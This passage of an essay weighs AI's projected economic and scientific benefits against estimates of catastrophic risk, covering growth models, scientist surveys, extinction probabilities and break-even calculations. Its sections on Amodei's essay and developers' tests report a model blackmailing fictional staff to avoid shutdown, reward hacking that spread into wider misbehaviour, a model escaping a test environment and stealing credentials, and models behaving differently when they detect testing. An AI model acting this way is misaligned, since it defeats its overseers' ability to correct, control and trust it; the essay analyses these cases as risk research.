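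The loop also weakens if some essential work still needs people. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) argued that the essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth, rather than the tasks machines do well. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considered nine objections of this kind, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. It concluded that growth about ten times as fast as today's was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

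The next table shows how far apart these estimates are. It starts from an output of 100 per person and assumes growth of 2% a year without AI, roughly the American average over the past 150 years. It also treats a gain in productivity as an equal gain in output.

| Assumption | Output per person after ten years |
|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 121.9 |
| Acemoglu's 0.66% gain | 122.7 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model's 1.5% gain | 123.7 |
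| Growth ten times as fast, at 20% a year | 619.2 |

An economist and an AI developer who disagree about the benefits may therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will soon be able to do almost everything people do. Acemoglu's method is designed for small changes, so it no longer applies if AI will soon be that capable. Otherwise, the method is reasonable and needs only better inputs.

### Software and jobs

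Programming is a good place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI quickly and their work leaves records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

We can compare these numbers with the 27% saving in labour costs that Acemoglu assumed. If coding activity rises by 180% with the same number of programmers, each unit of activity takes 64% less labour, which makes his assumption look far too low. If we count releases instead, each takes 23% less labour, so his assumption looks slightly generous. Customers can only use what is released, so his estimate is more plausible than the headline figure suggests. Releases are an imperfect measure too, since a major new program and a small update each count as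 one. Downloads may also lag behind, and people have limited time to try new software.

The productivity formula counts what employers save, but not any resulting loss to people looking for a first job. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find that AI had displaced workers across the economy. The gap could appear without mass layoffs if companies kept their experienced staff and hired fewer beginners. It is hard to prove that AI caused the whole gap, because the occupations most exposed to AI differ from others in many ways.

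### Scientific discoveries

Developers emphasise faster science more than any other benefit, and the evidence for it comes mostly from asking scientists. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of more than 600 scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind led the work, with colleagues from MIT. Nearly half of the scientists said they used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research.

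For someone who works 40 hours a week, this means the same work would take 47 hours without AI, a speed-up of about 1.2. If the scientists are right about the time they save, the benefit is real but much smaller than tenfold. The survey also supports the biologists' objection to Amodei. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reported that nearly half of the researchers had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI had made it easier to come up with hypotheses but not to test them, and *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) also reported that it was helping less in the laboratory. The scientists also spent a lot of time checking AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues found a shift towards safer questions, which might make the big discoveries in Amodei's argument less likely.

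Individual discoveries raise the question of how much credit AI deserves. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, because a model can contribute usefully to work that people have nearly finished. To estimate the benefit of AI here, we would need to know how much later the group would have made the discovery on its own. If it would have taken a few more months, the benefit is having access to the enzyme system those few months earlier.

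The evidence is more impressive in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. These checks are very reliable, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, and mathematicians have to judge whether the theorem is interesting. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

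Mathematics is also the field where Amodei's limits matter least. A mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and a computer can check a formal proof. The manuscripts are therefore good evidence that AI can produce a great deal of research when thinking is the main bottleneck. They are much weaker evidence about medicine, where a correct idea still needs years of experiments and trials.

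### OpenAI's survey of scientists

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI published *Science at the Frontier*, a summary of a study of how scientists use ChatGPT. It reported in a heading that 98% of surveyed scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The question was hypothetical, so this is weaker support than it sounds for OpenAI's claims about the benefits of the AI it sells.

*OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a survey in which respondents imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, then estimated how much sooner it would come with AI. Of the 250 people who answered, 244 (97.6%) expected it sooner. About 72% expected it at least three years sooner, and 21.6% expected it seven to ten years sooner.

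These answers are optimistic, but less optimistic than Amodei's. Gaining three years means making the discovery in seven years instead of ten, which is about 1.4 times as fast, and gaining seven years means making it about 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would mean gaining nine of the ten years, so at most the 54 people in the top group could have expected it. The other 196 expected less, although they may have been thinking of weaker systems than Amodei's powerful AI.

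The survey measured expectations, so it can't show that AI has sped up discovery. The respondents had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then volunteered to answer questions about AI, so they were probably more enthusiastic about it than most scientists. The study had not been peer reviewed.

The respondents also estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, averaged over eight kinds of research activity. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports estimates of almost three times as long for programming and twice as long for generating ideas. These gains are much larger than the seven hours a week in Google's survey. The results may differ because the surveys asked different questions, since a person can be twice as fast at the tasks they use AI for and still spend most of the week on other things. Self-reports are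 also a weak measure of time saved, because people have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI.

The scientists' use of ChatGPT is more informative than their expectations of it. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), the full report behind the summary, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, while requests for AI to carry out a whole research project made up only 0.4%. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or corrections. At the time of the study, they were using AI mainly as an assistant rather than as the virtual biologist that Amodei described.

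Liao and colleagues warned that faster work on some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain slow. When respondents chose up to three things that held back their research, 51.8% chose a lack of time or staff, 43.8% a lack of money, and 25.5% difficulty in validating or reproducing results. AI could plausibly help with the lack of time or staff, but making ideas easier to produce won't fund a laboratory. About 45% also said that having to check or correct the model's answers limited its usefulness. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, worried that scientists who ask AI for ideas may crowd into popular topics, a concern that the OpenAI researchers shared.

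### Who receives the gains

None of these estimates measures who would be better off. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts at three-quarters of the old cost, it can charge its clients less, pay its staff more or keep the difference as profit. The company that supplies the AI can also raise its price to take a share. Who gets the saving depends largely on competition. If many companies offer equally good AI, customers should get most of it, but a supplier with no close competitor can keep much more.

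Acemoglu expected AI's effects to be more even across groups of workers than those of earlier automation, but found no evidence that AI would reduce wage inequality. He also predicted a wider gap between income from capital, such as profits, and income from work. Some of the new activity might be harmful. For example, a company that designs algorithms to manipulate people online adds to measured output when it makes money, although those people may be worse off.

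Amodei was less confident about distribution than about invention, because economies depend on human institutions and are harder to predict. He guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. Health campaigns have eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio, and some future treatments would be easy to distribute, such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once.

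His economic hopes are much harder to meet. In what he called a dream scenario, developing economies would grow by 20% a year, which he thought could raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person to China's current level in five to ten years. He put the region's income at about $2,000 per person, which would grow at that rate to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's is around $13,000, so catching up would take slightly more than ten years even in the dream scenario. If the 20% refers to the whole economy, population growth would make it take longer. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the late 20th century managed about 10% a year, which would raise income per person to only $5,200 after a decade.

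Amodei expected that in rich countries, competition would lower the price of new treatments and voters would demand access to them. He thought people would keep their economic value for a while, because if AI can do 90% of a job, the person doing it becomes more productive at the remaining 10%. In the long run, he expected AI to become so capable and cheap that this would no longer hold. He thought a universal basic income might then be part of the answer, but suspected it would be only a small part. He did not estimate how the gains would be shared.

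Access to the tools is uneven too. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientific use of AI is concentrated in countries with large scientific workforces, so faster research may at first favour places that already do the most. But those who make a discovery don't always gain the most from it. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, and a cheap, effective single-dose vaccine would be worth far more to their families than its sales would add to any country's output.

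## How the dangers are estimated

No AI catastrophe has happened, so people estimate the chance of one by describing how it could come about and then judging how likely that is. The description can be detailed and well supported even when the probability is little more than a guess.

### The dangers in Amodei's essay

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* is one of the fullest accounts of the dangers by the head of a developer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought it worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei asks readers to suppose that 50 million people appear in about 2027, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as everyone else. He then lists five things a national security adviser should worry about.

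One worry is that advanced AI systems might have aims of their own. Amodei thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they tried, so the risk depends on whether they would try. He argues that training gives models many strange behaviours that nobody intended, some of them coherent and persistent, and some destructive. A flaw that harms a few people when a system is weak could threaten everyone when it is very capable. This is a more modest claim than the view that training inevitably produces AI that seeks power, which he rejects. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to LeCun, that a machine trained to follow instructions has no source of dangerous impulses.

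Amodei's evidence comes from experiments. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown. In another experiment, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had concluded it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling it that cheating was welcome. He infers that training probably contains a vast number of such traps, some of which developers may notice too late.

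Critics object that researchers design these experiments to produce bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may create similar traps by accident. This is a good defence of the cheating experiment, which used real training tasks, but a weaker one of the blackmail test. That test put a finished model in an invented situation, so it matters how often a real company would put a model in a similar situation.

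Advanced AI systems might obey anyone who uses them, including terrorists. Few people who want to kill millions are able to, because making a biological weapon takes great skill, and people with that skill usually have careers and a lot to lose. An AI that guided an untrained person through the process would remove this protection. Amodei worries more about biology than cyberattacks because a disease spreads by itself, while defenders need time to organise vaccines and treatment.

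Amodei takes most seriously the objection that hardly anyone would go through with such an attack. Most violent people may lack the patience for months of work, and the disease might kill them too. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as many people could carry one out, but that small chances add up. If a million people could carry out an attack, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in any given year, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be 63%. If each person were a hundred times less likely to do it, the chance would fall to 1%, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

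Amodei is probably even more worried about governments and other powerful groups using AI to seize power. A dictator needs people to carry out orders, and some of them refuse, but autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove that obstacle. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that lead in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, presumably including his own. He thinks nuclear weapons might not deter a conqueror, because powerful AI might find a way to disable them, or because a takeover by propaganda and surveillance might never present a clear moment to retaliate.

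Amodei worries that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a prediction he first made in 2025. People who lost their jobs to earlier machines could move to other work. He expects this to be harder with AI because it is improving quickly and can do many kinds of mental work at once, so when someone loses a job in finance, similar jobs in law and consulting may be gone too. He also fears that extreme wealth will let people buy control of governments. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of America's annual output, and Elon Musk's had passed that share by January 2026.

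The fifth category covers indirect effects, including unforeseen ones. Amodei's examples include treatments that make people smarter but less stable, addiction to AI companions, and a loss of purpose.

Amodei doesn't put a probability on any of the five dangers, and says he is not trying "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Separate probabilities would be hard to add up because precautions against one danger can make another worse. Building AI slowly might prevent a takeover by machines but allow an autocracy to get ahead, and surveillance that stops terrorists could also help a tyrant. By June 2026, Amodei had become more specific about timing. He thought the latest models already posed cyber risks, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind".

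Estimates of extinction risk leave out much of the harm that a calculation of expected net benefit has to include, such as a pandemic that kills ten million people or a permanent world dictatorship that everyone survives.

### Does Amodei caricature the pessimists?

Amodei criticises "doomerism", by which he means treating catastrophe as inevitable or thinking about it in quasi-religious terms. He says pessimists assume AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas real models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text.

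In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz called this a clear straw man. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known pessimist, who says his standard example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips because a single goal is easier to explain. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would also find power useful. Another critic, Harlan Stewart, complained that Amodei doesn't name the people he is criticising. Stewart also objected that Amodei asks them to prove that AI will be disastrous, when developers ought to show that it won't be.

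Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes little difference to his argument. But Amodei also questioned whether models pursue goals as relentlessly as the argument requires. A model trained to write software might understand that controlling the world's computers would help it finish, and still only write the software. Many capable people recognise opportunities to gain power and don't take them.

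Mowshowitz expects this restraint to disappear as AI becomes more capable, because a sufficiently advanced system would increasingly act like one that simply chooses the most effective plan. Companies may also prefer systems that pursue goals more effectively. People disagree about whether training can keep a very capable system restrained, and neither side can settle the question with today's models.

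### Individual estimates

In 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, a range that International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* still quoted in 2026. At an Axios event in September 2025, he said 25%.

Several people gave their views on the dangers of AI in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that there was a more than 10% chance AI could kill all humans and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the estimate was his own, not the company's. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize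 for his work on machine learning, discussed the 10% figure on the BBC's *Newsnight*, as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes a warning without a number from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who wrote an influential 2016 paper with Amodei and others.

| Speaker | Date | Wording | Outcome | Period |
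|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2023 | "somewhere between 10 and 25 percent" | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None |
| Amodei | September 2025 | "25%" | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Musk | March 2024 | "about 10% or 20% or something like that" | AI ends humanity | None |
| Hinton | September 2026 | "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
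| Hubinger | September 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Christiano | September 2026 | "meaningful risk" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" |
| Yudkowsky, with Nate Soares | 2025 | "everyone dies" | Extinction | After anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods |
| LeCun | October 2024 | "complete B.S." | AI threatens humanity | None |

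The figures near 10% were not reached independently. Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton. Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" when an interviewer put it to him, which is weaker than offering it as his own estimate. In 2024, Hinton said that his personal impression was above 50% and that he gave a lower figure because other experts were less worried. Learning from colleagues is sensible, but three people who have adjusted to each other's views provide less evidence than three who worked alone.

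### Converting one estimate into another

A probability over several years implies an annual rate if the danger is the same every year. Let *p* be the probability over *n* years. Then

Annual probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

A 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years is equivalent to a constant annual chance of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. This is slightly more than 1% because each year's chance applies only if a catastrophe hasn't already happened. At the same annual rate, the chance over thirty years would be 27%.

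Hinton's estimate of the annual risk may have risen. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10–20% chance of extinction from AI within three decades, which is about 0.35–0.74% a year. The 10% he accepted in 2026 was for a single decade, which is about 1.05% a year. That annual rate is between 1.4 and 3 times as high, even though the percentage he gave is the same or lower.

Most of these people expect the annual risk to change over time, though, rather than stay constant. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. On his view, the risk should later rise sharply. It might fall again if people learned to control such systems. The annual figure is therefore useful for comparing time frames, but not for estimating next year's risk.

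Yudkowsky's estimate, like Marcus Williams's 70%, is conditional. Someone who sees a 95% chance of extinction if a company builds superhuman AI, and a 20% chance that a company builds it within ten years, has a ten-year estimate of 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%, ignoring other ways AI could cause extinction. This person might give nearly the same ten-year figure as Hubinger despite being much more pessimistic about what superhuman AI would do.

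No formula can convert the probability of one outcome into the probability of another, as a 2023 post by Christiano shows. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that period at 46%. Any of these could be quoted as his P(doom). He warned that the numbers were rough and might differ if he produced them on another day.

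### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Most people who state a probability don't explain how they reached it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, explained his in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. To estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, he divided the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

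| Premise, in short | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build very capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
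| People lose control of their future for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the estimates gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Moderate changes to the individual estimates could produce an increase of that size. Raising both of the 40% figures to 57%, for example, would be enough.

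The main advantage of this method is that it shows where people disagree. AI has improved quickly since 2021, so someone might now be certain of the first premise, but that alone would raise the total only to 7.9%. To get from there to 50%, or down to 0.1%, they would have to disagree with the report's estimates of how hard it is to make AI safe or whether people would stop it in time.

The total is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Few people can tell whether their confidence in such a premise is 40% or 50%, so the method can't produce a precise answer. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to assess the report, and their totals ranged from far below 1% to more than 77%.

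Some critics say a chain of premises makes disaster look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and calculated that a 50% chance at each would give him about a 2% chance of winning it. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones should rise.

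AI could follow the same pattern, because developers who turn out to be bad at making systems safe may also be bad at noticing trouble and stopping it. If two premises each have a 50% chance of being true but are always true together, the chance that both are true is 50%, not the 25% that comes from multiplying. Carlsmith's calculation avoids this mistake in principle, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. But people may not really imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened before they estimate the fifth. They may instead give the probability that seems right today, which would be too low.

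The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, leaving out others such as engineered pandemics and dictators whose AI obeys them perfectly. If these other routes together had a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070, independently of the first, the combined risk would be 1 − (0.949 × 0.97), or about 8%.

Breaking a story into steps can also exaggerate the risk. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so they may assign 20% to a premise that deserves 1% simply because it appears in a serious report. A list of premises also draws their attention to the ways things could go wrong rather than to the many occasions on which someone could intervene. Nobody knows whether these errors are larger than the ones that understate the risk.

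### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't think such estimates should guide governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they considered three ways to justify a probability:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of similar drivers. No comparable set of cases exists for extinction by AI.
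- **Theory.** Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. No theory of similar quality predicts what a superhuman AI would do.
- **Judgement.** This leaves personal opinion, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

We usually know that someone's judgement is good because they have been right before on similar questions. Nobody has such a record on human extinction. Getting through the next ten years safely wouldn't refute Hubinger's figure, because a 10% risk usually doesn't come true. Hinton partly agrees with the critics. According to International Business Times, he told CNN that anyone who gives probabilities like these is "just making a wild guess". LeCun dismisses the percentages as gut feelings.

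Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about what governments may do as well as what is true. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify it with reasons those people could accept, and that one expert's intuitive estimate of a risk isn't enough when another expert's is a hundred times lower.

The blogger Scott Alexander had already defended probabilities of this kind in 2024, arguing that people can use a number to express how confident they are without claiming to have much evidence for it. "Unlikely" expresses the same judgement less clearly, since it could mean 1% to one listener and 30% to another. A government that lets developers continue without restrictions is acting as if the risk is small enough to accept, even if it never states a probability.

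Both sides have a point, and whose point matters more depends on the policy. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation, so a cheap programme that achieved this would be worthwhile whether the overall risk was 1% or 20%. A worldwide ban on advanced AI, however, would give up enormous benefits, so it could be justified if the risk were 20% but not if it were 1%. Unreliable estimates are therefore least helpful for decisions that would sacrifice the most. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that would do good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

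Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack the arguments behind the estimates and complain that AI safety researchers have no standard argument or single text that a critic could answer. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs, so they have a financial interest in the answer, although this doesn't make them wrong. Their title points to a real problem, because no observation can count against a theory if it treats good behaviour as a sign that an AI is hiding its intentions and bad behaviour as a sign that it is dangerous. But direct evidence of an extinction would come too late to use. It is fair to ask pessimists to say in advance what they expect to see in weaker systems, such as resistance to shutdown, and to lower their estimates if it doesn't appear.

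### What developers' own tests can add

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and the results are relevant to some of Carlsmith's premises. Financial Express describes an experiment in which a model that could exploit flaws in its training broke out of a simulated test environment and stole credentials. A single result like this shows that such behaviour is possible, and makes it harder to argue, as LeCun does, that machines won't do such things unless somebody builds them to. But it doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use or whether anyone would stop it.

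Tests of a model's abilities often show how much it multiplies a person's chance of success, but estimating the danger requires the actual chance. Amodei reported that by mid-2025 language models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Tripling a 0.1% chance gives 0.3%, while tripling a 20% chance gives 60%. The estimate also depends on how many people would try and how well the model's safeguards work. Developers can't test how many people would try, but they can test safeguards such as Anthropic's filter, which detects and blocks dangerous answers and should reduce the risk.

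Even a perfect test score leaves some risk. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that performs a million similar tasks a day could then fail about 3,000 of them. Most of those failures might be harmless, but the test can't rule out a rare harmful one.

The trials are also only informative if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Amodei reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe that nobody was testing it, and its behaviour got worse.

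A safety test tells us less if a dangerous model can recognise it and behave well to pass. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the new model is dangerous to about 1.2%. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 8.6%. Looking inside a model for signs of deception could help, because it doesn't rely on behaviour alone, but researchers can't yet read a model's intentions reliably.

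The largest gap is between the systems that developers can test and those that people fear. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that deployed systems could not take control of humanity, according to International Business Times. That conclusion is compatible with Hubinger's estimate, which concerns superintelligence. Amodei thinks new problems are especially likely when AI becomes more capable than people, because it will then have many more ways to deceive them. Developers can repeat their tests on every new model to look for trends, but the first model able to pass all the tests by deception would appear safer than earlier ones.

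## How benefits and dangers are weighed against each other

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the break-even risk of building AI, the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for its benefits. Their answers range from almost zero to 97%, mostly because they disagree about which benefits and whose lives to count.

### The break-even risk

Suppose AI will either kill everyone, with probability *d*, or go well. Let *u* stand for how good a person's life is, with death worth zero. Building AI is then the better bet if

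(1 − *d*) × *u*(with AI) > *u*(without AI)

and the two sides are equal when *d* reaches

Break-even risk = 1 − *u*(without AI) / *u*(with AI)

If AI made life twice as good, the break-even risk would be 50%. If it made life 10% better, it would be about 9%.

To use the formula, we need to know how much better life gets as people get richer. Ten times the consumption (what people spend on goods and services) doesn't make life ten times as good, because people buy what they need most first. Economists use a curvature parameter to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When the parameter is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3 only a quarter as much.

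We also need to put a value on being alive. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers assign to a life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's annual consumption.

Now count today's consumption as 1 and the value of a year of life as 6, and suppose AI raises consumption tenfold:

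| Curvature | Value of a year at consumption *c* | Today | With AI | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln *c* | 6 | 8.30 | 28% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 6 | 6.90 | 13% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6 | 6.495 | 8% |

The break-even risk falls so fast because higher curvature limits how good life can get. At a curvature of 2, the first doubling of consumption adds 0.5 to the value of a year, the next fivefold increase adds 0.4, and any further increase adds at most 0.1. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of no more than 14%, because someone who already lives comfortably would gain little from consuming more compared with what they would lose by dying. Logarithmic utility has no such limit, so a big enough gain could justify almost any risk.

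If a year of life were worth twelve years' consumption instead of six, the three break-even risks would be 16%, 7% and 4%.

Nobody knows what curvature of the utility function is right for a decision about extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considered values from 0.7 to 2, which cover reasonable estimates from studies of individuals. It warned that applying these values to extinction assumes that one person's willingness to shift consumption between years also measures humanity's willingness to risk extinction. These choices are very different because a person who saves too little can save more next year, but extinction is irreversible.

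### Jones's models of growth and extinction

Jones did his first rough sums out of curiosity, while watching developers struggle with AI's promise and danger, according to SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*. In the first model he published, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but every year of using it brings the same small chance that everyone dies. A planner who cares equally about everyone decides how long to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

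Growth rate > annual risk × value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is in years of consumption. At a risk of 1% a year, the cost today is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner starts. At 2%, the cost is 12% and the planner never starts.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so the planner eventually stops using AI. With a 1% annual risk of extinction and logarithmic utility, this happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a utility curvature of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. Jones called his annual risks "completely made up", but they show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner with logarithmic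 utility never uses AI.

The second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble when AI arrives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner gives less weight to later years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for four kinds of success. In two of them, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
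|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At curvatures of 2 and 3, growth alone justifies less risk than in the tenfold example, because the gains take years to arrive and people would have grown richer even without AI.

At those curvatures, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Extra consumption can improve a year only up to a limit, but an extra year of life adds the whole value of that year. In Jones's model, a life is worth 50 discounted years at the normal death rate and 67 at half that rate. This gain alone would justify a 25% risk, which is why the figures for half the deaths are so similar at curvatures of 2 and 3. Anyone defending a large gamble therefore has to argue that AI will make people live much longer, as well as making them rich.

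Jones acknowledged that his model leaves out delay and safety work, which might lower the risk before anyone takes it. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to let the planner pause to make AI safer. Houlden later found an error in the code, and correcting it revealed cases in which pausing was the best choice.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A planner who would accept a 4% risk should still pay to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much, using the same $10 million value of a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, which is more than America produces per person in a year. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this value could justify spending about 5% of national output every year.

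Jones estimated that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high.

The right amount to spend depends on how much risk the money removes. If $100,000 per person removed only a tenth of a 1% risk, the benefit would be worth $10,000. Jones at first thought the question was "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", DT Next reports. He found that spending at least 1% of output a year was justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even when he gave no weight to future generations. This result is more useful than a single cut-off for deciding what to do now, because it supports safety work whether or not the remaining risk is acceptable.

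### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned about extinction from AI for more than two decades. But his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that people now alive would often gain from taking a large risk. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for them either. He compared humanity to a patient considering surgery that might kill them at once, but without which they will eventually die of severe heart disease.

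His simplest calculation uses the break-even formula with years of life in place of wellbeing. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of them would die each year, and they would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on AI practically abolishing ageing, not just curing some diseases.

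This calculation compares superintelligence now with never having it. Bostrom also asked how long to wait if safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year:

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
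| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |

The longest waits before deploying advanced AI are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting loses lives that AI could have saved and makes AI little safer, while if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough.

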